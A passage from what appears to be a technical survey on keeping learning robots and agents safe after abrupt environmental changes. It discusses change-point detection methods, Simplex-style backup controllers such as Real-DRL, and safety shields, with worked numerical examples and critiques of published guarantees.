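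The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test does not need a guess at the distribution after the change. It tries every possible change point, fits the readings before and after each one, and checks how much better two distributions explain the data than one. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, prove upper limits on its delay. For a run of 10,000 steps, a shift of one standard deviation, a 1% chance of any false alarm and a 1% chance that the alarm comes later than the limit, the limit is 141 steps if the average before the change is known. If that average is unknown, the theorem requires at least 596 readings before the change, and the limit is 638 steps even after 9,000 such readings. A CUSUM test given both distributions, with a similar false alarm rate, would need about 28 steps on average. This comparison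 favours CUSUM, since 28 is an average and the other figures are upper limits, which were loose in simulation when neither distribution was known. But some of the gap exists because the GLR test is not given both distributions.

An agent also has to choose which signal to monitor. Most methods monitor how well a learned model predicts the next state. An agent could monitor reward instead, but a drop in reward may come too late to prevent harm, and in tasks with sparse rewards it may appear only after a long sequence of actions.

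### A library of models

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, describe a method called MBCD that keeps one dynamics model and one policy for each task it has met. Each model is a group of neural networks that predicts the next state and reward as a normal distribution. MBCD runs a separate CUSUM sum for every stored task *k*, comparing its model with the one in use:

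$$W_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ W_k + \log \frac{p_k}{p_{\text{current}}}\right)$$

MBCD keeps an additional sum for a task that no stored model fits. This sum grows when the current model's predictions are off by more than a preset number of standard deviations, so the designer has to choose the smallest change worth detecting but doesn't have to describe the change. When one or more sums exceed the threshold, the agent switches to the task with the largest sum. If that is the unknown task, MBCD starts a new model and trains a new policy, starting from a copy of the old one.

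Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on the HalfCheetah runner with a headwind, a disabled or reversed joint, and a new target speed. They set the threshold to 100, which corresponds to about one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps if the models are exact. With a KL of 0.5, the delay would be 200 steps, yet the sums crossed the threshold only a few steps after each change. Crossing it in five steps requires a gain of 20 per step, which is 40 times the gain at a KL of 0.5. The changes that MBCD caught were therefore very large compared with those in the table above, and the short delays are little evidence of how quickly it would detect subtler ones.

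When known tasks returned, MBCD reused the right policy, while a method with a single model and policy had to adapt again. After initial training, MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that had the best policy for every task and switched to it without delay, even when the task changed every 25 steps. These experiments measured reward but not safety cost.

The CUSUM guarantee assumes correct distributions, but a new model starts untrained. MBCD therefore suspends the test for a warm-up period after it detects a new task, until the networks in the group roughly agree. MBCD would miss a second change during that period. For example, if a robot's leg failed and the damage spread to another joint a few seconds later, the model would learn a mixture of both conditions as one task.

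### Prediction error that drifts anyway

A learning agent's prediction error changes even when the task doesn't, since the model is still improving and the policy keeps leading it to new states. A fixed threshold can mistake this drift for a change of task. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, compares each error with a rolling baseline instead. The agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. The detector takes one reading of the model's prediction loss every 100 frames and expresses it as *z*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average of 100 recent readings. It then updates a sum:

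$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 8. The slack of 0.5 makes the sum fall while readings are normal.

Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot and ran the detector in three trials. The alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames (2 to 10 readings) after the change, and never before it. The agent then discarded old experience and recovered as well as it did when it knew of the change immediately. Much of the delay arises because the detector reads the loss only every 100 frames and cannot raise an alarm between readings.

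Yang did not calibrate the detector to a false alarm rate, and three trials without a false alarm are too few to establish one. If the trials followed the schedule of the main experiments, the detector was active for about 340 readings before each change, or roughly 1,000 in all. Even if those readings were independent, the absence of false alarms would still be compatible with a rate of one every 34,000 frames.

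The rolling baseline can also absorb a real change. Suppose the loss rises permanently by 0.6 standard deviations. The sum at first grows by 0.1 per reading, but the new readings gradually raise the baseline. After about 20 readings, the excess falls below the slack of 0.5 and the sum stops growing at a little over 1, far below 8. Apart from chance alarms, the detector then treats the changed task as normal. A designer could add a second, fixed baseline recorded when the agent last passed its safety tests. This would catch such a change, but ordinary learning would also set off more alarms.

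### Bayesian detection with restarts

For tasks with a small, finite number of states, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give each pair of state and action its own detector. The detector maintains many forecasters, each of which uses only the data since its own starting time. A forecaster predicts a next state from how often it has followed so far:

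$$\frac{\text{times this state followed} + 1}{\text{observations} + \text{number of states}}$$

Each forecaster adds one to every state's count before calculating probabilities, so if one of three states accounts for seven of ten observations, its estimated probability is 8/13, or 62%. After a change, the oldest forecaster still uses all its counts from before the change, so one that started near the change soon predicts better. Each forecaster has a weight based on how well it has predicted. When a younger forecaster outweighs the oldest, the detector signals a change, and the agent discards its data and starts again.

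Alami and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level and that the detection delay has the same form as for CUSUM, which is the logarithm of the false alarm level, divided by KL. In small synthetic problems, their agent performed nearly as well as one that was told of every change. They acknowledge that the method favours large changes.

The delay is measured in observations of one state and action, so it can be long in real time. If the agent takes that action in that state once every 1,000 steps, 18 observations take 18,000 steps, or half an hour at ten steps a second.

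### Novelty detection without a threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that choosing a threshold requires some idea of what changes to expect. Their method uses a world model that estimates the current state from its history and the latest camera image. It compares this full estimate with estimates that leave out one or both inputs. Writing *D* for the KL divergence between the full estimate and one that uses only the named input, the method reports a novelty when:

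$$D(\text{history}) > D(\text{nothing}) - D(\text{image})$$

In a familiar environment, history predicts the present well, so the left side is small. After a change, history becomes misleading and the left side rises. The image may also be hard to interpret on its own, which lowers the right side.

The researchers compared the new method with RIQN, an earlier detector that applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of several models. On unchanged tasks, the new method gave false positives at most 1% of the time in every environment. RIQN's false positive rate averaged 28% on simulated robots and 31% on Atari games, and reached 68% on one balancing task. If the 1% applies to each step, a machine taking ten steps a second could still raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. It would need to accumulate these signals over time before acting on them, which would again require a threshold.

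The method detected visible changes easily, reacting immediately when the cars in the Atari game Freeway became invisible. But when the experimenters changed the joint damping of a four-legged robot, the average detection delay was 90 to 113 steps, and the novelty score separated changed from unchanged conditions no better than chance. RIQN did about as badly. Damping strongly affects control but barely alters a camera image, so a robot should also monitor its joint sensors.

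### Changes where the agent no longer goes

All these detectors depend on data that the policy produces. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents in a small grid world where lava ended the episode, then made the lava safe to cross. A Dreamer agent never found the shortcut because it had learned to avoid the lava, though the only harm was a slower route. In the reverse experiment, harmless lava became harmful, and agents whose route crossed it could learn this only by stepping in. If their usual route had avoided the lava, they would not have detected the change until a blocked path forced them across.

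A detector can also make the opposite error and report a change when none has occurred. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe an agent that always passed through a door from left to right and so never saw its back. When they started the agent on the other side, the detector reported the back of the door as a change in the world. In a test with a disabled goal, training from both sides beforehand raised detection accuracy from 49% to 91%. Wide experience before deployment therefore makes later alarms more reliable, although nobody can cover every situation in advance.

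Some algorithms explore specifically to detect changes. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds a detector to any ordinary learning algorithm and inserts probing episodes at regular intervals, during which the agent ignores its policy and chooses every action uniformly at random. DARLING uses this data only to detect changes, keeping a separate history of rewards and next states for each combination of state, action and step. It applies a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test to these histories and resets both the learner and the detector when the test signals a change.

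After *k* − 1 restarts, the share of episodes devoted to probing is:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sqrt{kSAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^2}$$

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps per episode and *T* the number of episodes. With 40 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 50,000 episodes, as in a benchmark with four connected rooms, one episode in 1,309 is a probe. If no alarm occurs, the agent runs 39 probing episodes and takes 390 random actions. The share of probing episodes rises with every restart and is ten times as high after 99 restarts.

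Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING's dynamic regret grows no faster than √(*SAH*³*NT*) for *N* changes, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The proof requires that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect enough data, and that random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability at every step. Regret measures only lost reward, so the theorem does not guarantee safety.

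DARLING earned more reward than its rivals in ten benchmarks, but the published settings leave it unclear how much the detector contributed. One benchmark has 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, so the formula gives only ten probing episodes in 50,000. With the stated threshold, the GLR test needs at least 14 readings from the same state, action and step before it can raise an alarm, however large the change. If the experiments used these settings, the detector could never have raised an alarm in that benchmark, and the higher reward must have come from something else, such as the underlying learner. The researchers criticise an earlier method, MASTER, because its test would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could raise an alarm. They also say that almost all of their experiments violate the theorem's assumptions.

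### Is random probing acceptable?

Random probing is harmless in a simulated grid, but a machine that can injure someone should not do it once deployed. If one random action in 100 causes harm, 390 of them cause about four accidents. The reachability assumption adds to the danger because it requires random actions to reach every state, including the edge of the table and the wrong side of the road, so the theorem cannot justify probing near those states.

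Research on safe exploration starts from a stricter rule. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) accepts poor performance while an agent learns but requires safety in every episode. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. A probing episode also puts a policy into use, so it must be safe even if such episodes are rare. Rarity could justify an unsafe probe only if the safety limit applied to average harm, and only if the machine and the people around it could recover from the worst outcome.

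Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that a safe state is useful to an agent only if the agent can both reach it and leave it safely. A designer can make probes safer by restricting them to actions that meet both conditions and scheduling them for times when a fault would do little harm. Pilots do the same when they move an aircraft's control surfaces through their full range before take-off. A robot could flex an idle joint while standing still, which would also expose the dormant actuator faults that Nguyen and Huynh studied. If each flex yields a KL of 0.5 and the robot does one a minute, an alarm takes about 18 minutes, so the designer can set the interval between flexes according to the longest tolerable delay.

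The list of safe probes comes from the old task, and a change may have made one of them dangerous or irreversible. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls it a fundamental obstacle that an agent must learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. One common answer is to assume a fallback action that is always safe. Small, reversible probes with a fallback ready limit the damage, but they will miss changes that appear only outside the tested range. If the agent later has to leave that range, it should treat what lies outside as unknown, whatever its old data show.

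### Small changes that matter and limits that leave no trace

KL measures how easy a change is to detect, which has little to do with how much harm it can do. Suppose the chance of a collision on each step rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the detector receives only a record of collisions. The risk has grown a thousandfold, but KL is only about 0.006. Each collision adds 6.9 to the CUSUM statistic, and each step without one subtracts about 0.001, so with a threshold of 9.2 the alarm cannot go off until there have been at least two collisions.

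The remedy is to monitor something that changes before the harm occurs, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the force needed to stay upright. Cooper and Meyn give the example of a car engine that makes a noise, then loses power, and seizes an hour later. If the seizure is the change point, the standard definition counts a warning during that hour as a false alarm, even though it would be useful to the driver. They therefore penalise an early alarm according to how early it is. Early warning is possible only when there are signs before the change, and a sudden break may give none.

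MBCD missed one of the changes it was tested on, a headwind. It never created a separate model for the wind because the wind barely affected how HalfCheetah moved, and the agent lost little reward by continuing with its normal policy. Missing the change was sensible on flat ground, but the same small push could matter much more for a robot walking along a ledge, and the detector would treat it the same way.

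If only the safety limit changes, the KL divergence between the data distributions before and after the change is zero, so the agent cannot detect the change from any amount of data. The agent should therefore treat the message announcing a new limit as a change point with no detection delay.

A change in what counts as unsafe shows up in the costs, which the methods described here don't monitor. MBCD and DARLING track next states and rewards, while Yang's detector uses the loss on predicted dynamics. If a warehouse starts to count driving through a certain aisle as a violation, its robots would see the same floor and earn the same reward. A designer can detect such a change by making the model also predict the cost of each step and running the same test on the errors in those predictions.

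### Repeated false alarms

A false alarm can do more damage than a short delay in detection. It may replace a good policy with an untrained one, since the resets in DARLING and in the method of Alami and colleagues erase what the agent has learned. It can also leave the detector unable to detect changes for a while. MBCD has to warm up a new model, and a GLR test has to collect a new baseline, which took at least 596 readings in the example above. In DARLING, each false alarm also increases the share of random episodes.

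In the previous section's violation budget, relearning took 5,000 steps and caused 250 violations. Suppose every false alarm triggers the same relearning, and the next false alarm comes on average 10,000 steps after relearning ends. At ten steps a second, the agent would spend a third of its time relearning and commit about 14,400 violations a day, even if the task never changed. Reducing false alarms to about one a day delays the response to a real change by 9 steps if KL is 0.5. At the budget's violation rate of 20% before the alarm, that adds fewer than two violations. If KL is 0.01, the delay of 446 steps still adds only about 89 violations.

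Monitoring more signals makes false alarms more likely unless the threshold also rises, and a higher threshold delays detection. A few well-chosen signals can therefore raise an alarm sooner than thousands of weak ones. In the benchmark with four rooms, DARLING keeps 1,600 histories of rewards and 64,000 of next states. A designer who split one permitted false alarm rate equally among 65,600 CUSUM tests would have to add about 11 to each threshold. At a KL divergence of 0.5, detection would then take another 22 readings.

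A designer can also set two thresholds on the same sum, with a milder response at the lower one. With a KL of 0.5, a robot could slow down when the sum reaches 9.2, after about 18 steps, and start relearning only when it reaches 13.7, after about 27. Most false alarms would then slow the robot but leave its policy unchanged.

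## Handing control to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, a second controller runs alongside the first and takes over whenever the machine comes close to an unsafe state. It can protect the machine in the steps before an alarm, which slowing down or relearning after the alarm cannot do.

An unverified learned policy normally runs the machine, while a simpler, verified backup controller computes its own commands in parallel. A monitor sends the policy's commands to the motors as long as the backup could still recover the machine, and otherwise sends the backup's. Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

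According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. An agent that learns while deployed is similar, because every training update replaces its controller with an untested one.

### A monitor that needs no change detector

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write the switching rule in roughly this form:

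$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{if the predicted next state lies in } R \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*R* is the region from which the backup can keep the machine safe. It has to be smaller than the set of safe states, because a car travelling fast one metre from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. Engineers can work out *R* in advance, or the monitor can test each state by simulating the backup from that state. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, the monitor simulates up to 100 steps, or five seconds, before it accepts an action.

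This rule does not refer to the task, so if a walking robot steps onto ice and begins to tip, the monitor reacts to the tipping, just as it would after a kick or a bad training update. In the earlier violation budget, a Simplex monitor would also have been active during the 18 steps before the alarm.

Some changes, such as the forbidden warehouse aisle, leave the state looking normal, so the monitor doesn't detect them until somebody redraws the safe region. Changes in dynamics are more dangerous because they alter *R*. A car at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but about 204 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. A monitor set for dry roads would hand over to the brakes 29 metres from an obstacle, which is far too late on ice. Simplex therefore doesn't need to detect that the task has changed, as long as its backup still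 works after the change.

### A teacher that also backs up the learner

Sha and colleagues have adapted Simplex for robots that keep learning after deployment. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) call the learned policy the student and the backup the teacher. Their SeC-Learning Machine reduces the state to one number, which is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of a safe region. On a real four-legged robot, the teacher took over when this number reached 0.65 and kept control for ten steps.

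The teacher holds on for a while because a student that regained control at the boundary might cross it again at once. Let *d*₀ be a squared measure of the distance from the teacher's target at the takeover, and δ the value at which the student may resume. If the teacher multiplies this measure by at most β per step, it needs to keep control for τ steps, where:

$$\tau \ge \frac{\ln(\delta / d_0)}{\ln \beta}$$

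With β = 0.9, reducing the measure to a tenth of its starting value takes 22 steps.

The SeC-Learning Machine also corrects the student's replay buffer, which stores past experience for training. It replaces the student's unsafe actions in the buffer with the ones the teacher took, so the student learns from what the robot actually did.

Cao and colleagues tested the system on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with friction outside the range used in training. After two to five episodes of further learning, their system stayed within its safe region in the runs they plotted, while the original policy and a version that kept learning without a teacher both left their safe regions. They also tested it on a real robot that had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second and now had to walk at 0.35. The robot stayed safe from its first 15-second episode. After 20 episodes,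 or 300 seconds, it also walked safely with the teacher switched off.

A teacher can fail by letting the robot leave the safe region, or by keeping it safe without bringing it back to where the student may resume control. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) address the second failure with a formula for the minimum time the teacher should stay in control. Three steps are enough with their settings, and they used ten.

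In simulation, the system controlled a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, on rough ground with loose stones and trees. After 1,500 training episodes, the robot still hit an obstacle. The collision did not contradict the safety theorem, because the safety set limited only forward speed and body height. After 4,500 episodes, the robot reached its destination in 45 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for the teacher alone.

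### How Real-DRL works

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, develop this design further. Measuring the state *s* as a deviation from the target, they define two regions:

$$\text{safety set: } |Cs| < c \qquad\qquad \text{self-learning region: } |Cs| < \eta c$$

The matrix *C* selects the quantities that have limits, and *c* lists those limits. The fraction η is between 0 and 1, so the self-learning region lies inside the safety set. On the real robot, speed had to stay within 0.6 metres per second of the command and body height within 0.12 metres of its target. With η = 0.6, the student could act freely while speed was within 0.36 metres per second of the command and height within 0.072 metres of the target. The space between the two boundaries allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving.

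When the state reaches the inner boundary, the trigger hands control to the teacher. The teacher sets a target point χ times as far from the centre as the takeover state. If χ is 0.3 and the robot is moving 0.36 metres per second too fast, the target is an excess of 0.108 metres per second. The teacher then computes a simple control law that should bring the robot to the target while keeping it inside a small region around the target, called a patch.

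For this calculation, the teacher updates its physics model by putting the latest sensor readings into fixed equations of motion. It doesn't estimate friction or mass. For the walking robot, the relevant readings are the body's roll, pitch and yaw angles.

Solving for the control law took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on a small computer built for robots and 150 on a Raspberry Pi 4. A control step lasts 33 milliseconds, so a robot with the Raspberry Pi would go through more than four control steps before the new law was ready.

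The student regains control once the state returns to the self-learning region. The theorem shows that this will eventually happen but gives no bound on how long it takes.

The student keeps training whoever is in control. One replay buffer holds its own experience and another holds the teacher's, which comes mostly from near the edge. The share drawn from each depends on the current safety status *V*, which is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety set. For a batch of *L* samples, the number from the teacher is:

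$$n_{\text{teacher}} = \min\left(L,\ \lceil L(\rho_1 V + \rho_2) \rceil\right)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With a batch of 5, weight ρ₁ = 1 and offset ρ₂ = 0, a status of 0.5 gives 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so the teacher provides three samples and the student provides two. At a status of 1, the teacher provides all five.

The experiments used very different weights. For the simulated walking robot, ρ₁ was 0.01 and ρ₂ was 0.05 with batches of 512, so the teacher's share was almost constant, varying only between 26 and 31 samples. For the cart-pole, ρ₁ was 10 and ρ₂ was 0.1, which made the rule close to an on-off switch, because the teacher's samples fill the whole batch once *V* reaches 0.09.

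### What the experiments found

The cart-pole experiments tested individual parts of the design under random disturbances to the commands and friction. To test the batch rule, Mao and colleagues trained the student on a mix of cases, 90% similar to its earlier training and 10% very different. With the teacher off, the student stayed safe in the unusual cases much more reliably than a student trained from one ordinary buffer. In another comparison, students that learned from the teacher's experience improved faster and earned more reward than students that did not.

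The simulated Go2 learned from scratch on ground that changed from flat to uneven, with unexpected patches of ice. The table compares the systems after 4,500 episodes. CLF-DRL trains a policy with a reward for stability, and Phy-DRL adds a fixed model-based controller to the learned policy. Runtime assurance and Neural Simplex both use backup controllers that rely on a fixed model.

| System | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Energy |
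|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | 0 | Fell | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 1 | Hit an obstacle | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | Hit an obstacle | – | – |
| Teacher alone | 4 | Reached destination | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | 4 | Reached destination | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The table gives one outcome per system and no failure rates. In the similar test by Cai and colleagues, Phy-DRL passed all four waypoints after 4,500 episodes without a fall or collision, so its place in this ranking may depend on the terrain or on chance.

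On a real Unitree A1, Mao and colleagues repeated the change in walking speed from 0.6 to 0.35 metres per second. Phy-DRL left the safety set, both as trained in simulation and when it continued learning on the robot, while Real-DRL stayed inside it. They then tested Real-DRL on three combinations of disturbances that were new to the student, including a kick, a side push, a payload of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on the robot's back and a fault that interrupted the computer's service. The robot stayed safe under all three. If each combination ran once, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% (95% upper confidence bound).

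### Does the guarantee survive an abrupt change?

Real-DRL's safety theorem assumes a limit κ on the squared error of the teacher's model. Let *d* measure the squared distance from the teacher's target, with *d* below 1 inside the patch. The proof shows that at each step:

$$d_{t+1} < \alpha d_t + \frac{(1+\varphi)\kappa}{\varphi}$$

The designer chooses the factor α, which shrinks the distance, and the second term is the most that model error can add. In the cart-pole experiment α is 0.9, φ is 0.01 and κ is 0.0008, so the added term is 0.081. As long as that term stays below 0.1, *d* cannot rise above 1. Because κ is a squared quantity, the model error can grow by only 11% before this guarantee fails. A larger φ would tolerate more model error but make a suitable control law harder to find.

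Ice or a broken joint could easily increase the error by more than 11%. The teacher might still keep the system safe, since the system can leave the patch without leaving the safety set, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

Mao and colleagues add a correction for this case. At each step, the teacher compares the observed state with its prediction. If the error exceeds the assumed limit, the teacher changes its command to cancel the error. This helps if the error stays similar from one step to the next and the motors respond as the model expects. If a motor has failed, sending it a stronger command has no effect.

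The published settings also fail to satisfy the theorem's conditions. With each safety limit scaled to 1, the simulated Go2's teacher takes over at 0.6, but its patch extends only to 0.39, so the takeover happens outside the region the theorem covers. For the real robot, the paper gives η as 0.6 in the teacher's settings and 0.3 in the student's. If η is 0.6, the patch is again too small, extending only to 0.48, and if η is 0.3, the assumed model error is too large to guarantee that the robot returns to the inner region.

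The cart-pole's patch reaches 0.71, just past the takeover point of 0.7, but two of the theorem's other conditions conflict. The theorem describes the patch by a matrix. When the cart is 0.7 metres from the centre, one condition requires the matrix entry for position to be above 1.96 and the other requires it to be below 0.25. The experiments are therefore evidence that the method can work, but they do not test the guarantee as stated.

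One experiment bears directly on whether a change can break the backup. On ground strewn with stones, Mao and colleagues compared their teacher, which refreshes its model, with one whose model stayed fixed. The fixed-model teacher could not keep the robot safe, but the refreshed one did, even when someone kicked the robot. Refreshing the model evidently helps when the ground tilts the robot's body. No test involved removing a leg or disabling a motor, which would make the equations themselves wrong.

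A fault in a shared sensor could make every part of a Simplex system fail at once. The monitor might wrongly classify the state as safe while both controllers acted on false readings. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor for the two controllers, so that they share fewer weaknesses.

### Choosing the inner boundary

The backup takes over too late if the inner boundary is too far out, and interrupts a policy that was doing no harm if the boundary is too far in. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates in advance where the backup can recover under various conditions, then assembles the region that fits the current ones while the machine runs. For the wheeled robot in the study, which follows a path, the recoverable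 region can vary with how sharply the path bends. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The system stayed safe in simulation and on hardware when the researchers injected faults.

The buffer between the boundary and the safety limit must also be wide enough for the worst action the policy can take before the backup acts. The real robot's teacher may command accelerations of up to 10 metres per second squared, which can change the speed by up to 0.33 metres per second in one control step. With η = 0.6, the buffer is 0.24 metres per second wide, so if the student can command the same acceleration, a single bad action could take the robot from the inner region past the safety limit before the trigger reacts. With η = 0.3, the buffer is 0.42 metres per second wide, which is enough for one step but not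 two. Real-DRL's trigger uses only the current state, and Mao and colleagues suggest also predicting future states to give an early warning.

A designer can prepare for a change by drawing the boundary for the worst dynamics the machine may meet, but this reduces performance. To be able to stop within 29 metres on ice, the car above would have to drive at no more than 7.6 metres per second (27 kilometres per hour), even on dry roads.

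### Frequent takeovers

After an abrupt change, the old policy may keep returning to the boundary. If the backup takes control for ten steps each time and the policy lasts only ten steps in between, the backup runs the machine half the time. The policy then gathers experience of its own actions at half the normal rate and takes longer to relearn. In the simulated Go2 test, the backup controller (the teacher) alone also took 22% longer than Real-DRL and used 23% more energy.

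Cai and colleagues warn that a teacher that cannot return the robot to the self-learning region will dominate, and the student will never develop a high-performing policy. Longer takeovers that bring the robot well inside the region reduce switching, but they also leave the backup in control for more of the time. A sudden rise in takeovers is useful evidence, so a designer can feed the number of takeovers into a detector such as CUSUM and start relearning when it raises an alarm.

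### When no safe fallback exists

Simplex works only if some controller can make the machine safe from wherever the policy leaves it. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in mid-air or a car in fast traffic cannot. A fallback that used to work can also fail after a change. For example, a robot that crouches to steady itself may topple if it has lost a leg.

Several backup controllers can cover more changes than one. Jäger and colleagues let their monitor switch from one backup to another, as well as between the policy and a backup, so that it can pick the one that recovers fastest. The backups should depend on different parts of the machine, since two that need the same motor will both fail if it does. If no backup can cover a likely change, the designer has to restrict where or how fast the machine operates, or accept a limit on the probability of harm instead of a hard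 limit.

### Does the learner come to depend on rescue?

A policy that trains with a backup may never learn to stay safe without it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to study this, with ten random seeds for each set-up. In one task, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two dimensions. Agents that trained with a Simplex backup succeeded in 92% of tests with the backup on but only 34% with it off. When agents also received a small penalty for each rescue, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, penalised agents did about equally well with the backup (89%) and without it (92%), and on the pendulum task the backup made no difference. Agents therefore don't always become dependent on the backup, and the degree of dependence varied even between random seeds.

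Agents became least dependent when Simplex used a region worked out in advance. Hamilton and colleagues attribute Simplex's advantage to taking over late, which lets the agent explore more varied states than filters that correct single actions do.

Policies trained with such filters can become severely dependent on them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report that simulated robots trained with a filter collided in 98% of episodes after it was removed. The filter had replaced many unsafe proposed actions with the same safe one, so the policy never learned what the unsafe actions would have caused. It had also kept near-collisions out of the training data.

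To address this, Gadipudi and colleagues trained the policies on the actions the robots actually took and added the filter's outputs for artificial near-collision states. Policies that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter, but policies that observed the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

Real-DRL and the SeC-Learning Machine also train on the actions actually taken. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking task, doing so was not enough to keep the learner from depending on the backup controller. Real-DRL's teacher also supplies examples of recovery from the boundary, and on the cart-pole it rarely had to intervene after episode 50.

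Some researchers see little harm in a policy depending on a safety filter if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the best safe policy with a filter that prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter during training and deployment, and its policies learn to avoid needless overrides. However, the proof assumes that the task stays the same. An abrupt change can make the policy unsafe and break the filter at the same time, leaving a policy that has always relied on the filter with no other safeguard.

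## Tightening safety limits around a change

A backup controller usually takes over for several steps at a time. A shield instead checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those it predicts to be unsafe. An abrupt change can make a shield's model or limits outdated, so several recent methods adjust the shield. Some re-estimate how the machine responds to commands, and others lower the allowed risk when they predict a change.

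### Why a fixed shield can fail

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute a shield from a simplified model of the environment. The algorithm marks all unsafe states, then keeps marking states from which the environment could force the agent into a marked one, until there are none left to add. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in unmarked states. Where this is too strict, a probabilistic shield permits any action whose risk of a violation within a set number of steps is below a threshold.

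Suppose a drone flies north past a building, and the wind may push it north-east into the wall. If the model puts the chance of this at 5% and the threshold is 10%, the shield lets the drone fly north. If the wind strengthens and the true chance rises to 30%, the shield still calculates 5% and lets it fly. The guarantee holds only relative to the model, as Könighofer and colleagues stress. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) argues that some such model is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state.

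A threshold can go out of date even if the model is accurate. A limit of 0.1% risk per manoeuvre gives a total risk of about 1% on a trip with ten risky manoeuvres. If traffic gets heavier and the same trip now takes 200 of them, the total risk rises to 18%, even though the shield enforces the limit on every manoeuvre.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tested a shield whose assumptions stopped being true. In the test, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because a spark could ignite the gas. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. An agent with a fixed shield met the safety rules in 100% of training runs, where the assumption held, but in none of the later tests, where it didn't. When both conditions occurred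 at once, the two rules together prohibited every action, and this shield allowed whatever action the agent chose.

The adaptive shield detects the broken assumption and searches for a small change to the rules that makes them achievable again. Here it changed the first rule to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane", and the agent met the repaired rules in 100% of tests. The agent's normal operation is paused during the repair, which a mine pump can tolerate but a drone in flight may not. The new rule also accepts a higher risk of flooding to avoid an explosion, and engineers should settle such priorities in advance.

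### A filter that re-estimates the dynamics

AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, built a filter for changes in dynamics that nobody announces, such as a gust of wind or a dropped load. It uses a control barrier function *h*, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. In the simplest case, the filter requires every action to satisfy:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k)$$

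Here *x* is the state and α is between 0 and 1. If *h* is the distance to a wall and α is 0.1, a robot 2 metres away may come at most 20 centimetres closer in one step, and a robot 1 metre away may come at most 10 centimetres closer. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed.

To check this condition the filter has to predict the next state, which requires a model of the dynamics. AL-Sunni and colleagues keep a bank of thousands of models with different winds, loads and drag. At each step, the filter adds up each model's squared prediction errors over the last *W* steps:

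$$E_j = \sum_{i=k-W+1}^{k} \left\|x_i - \hat{x}_i^{\,(j)}\right\|^2$$

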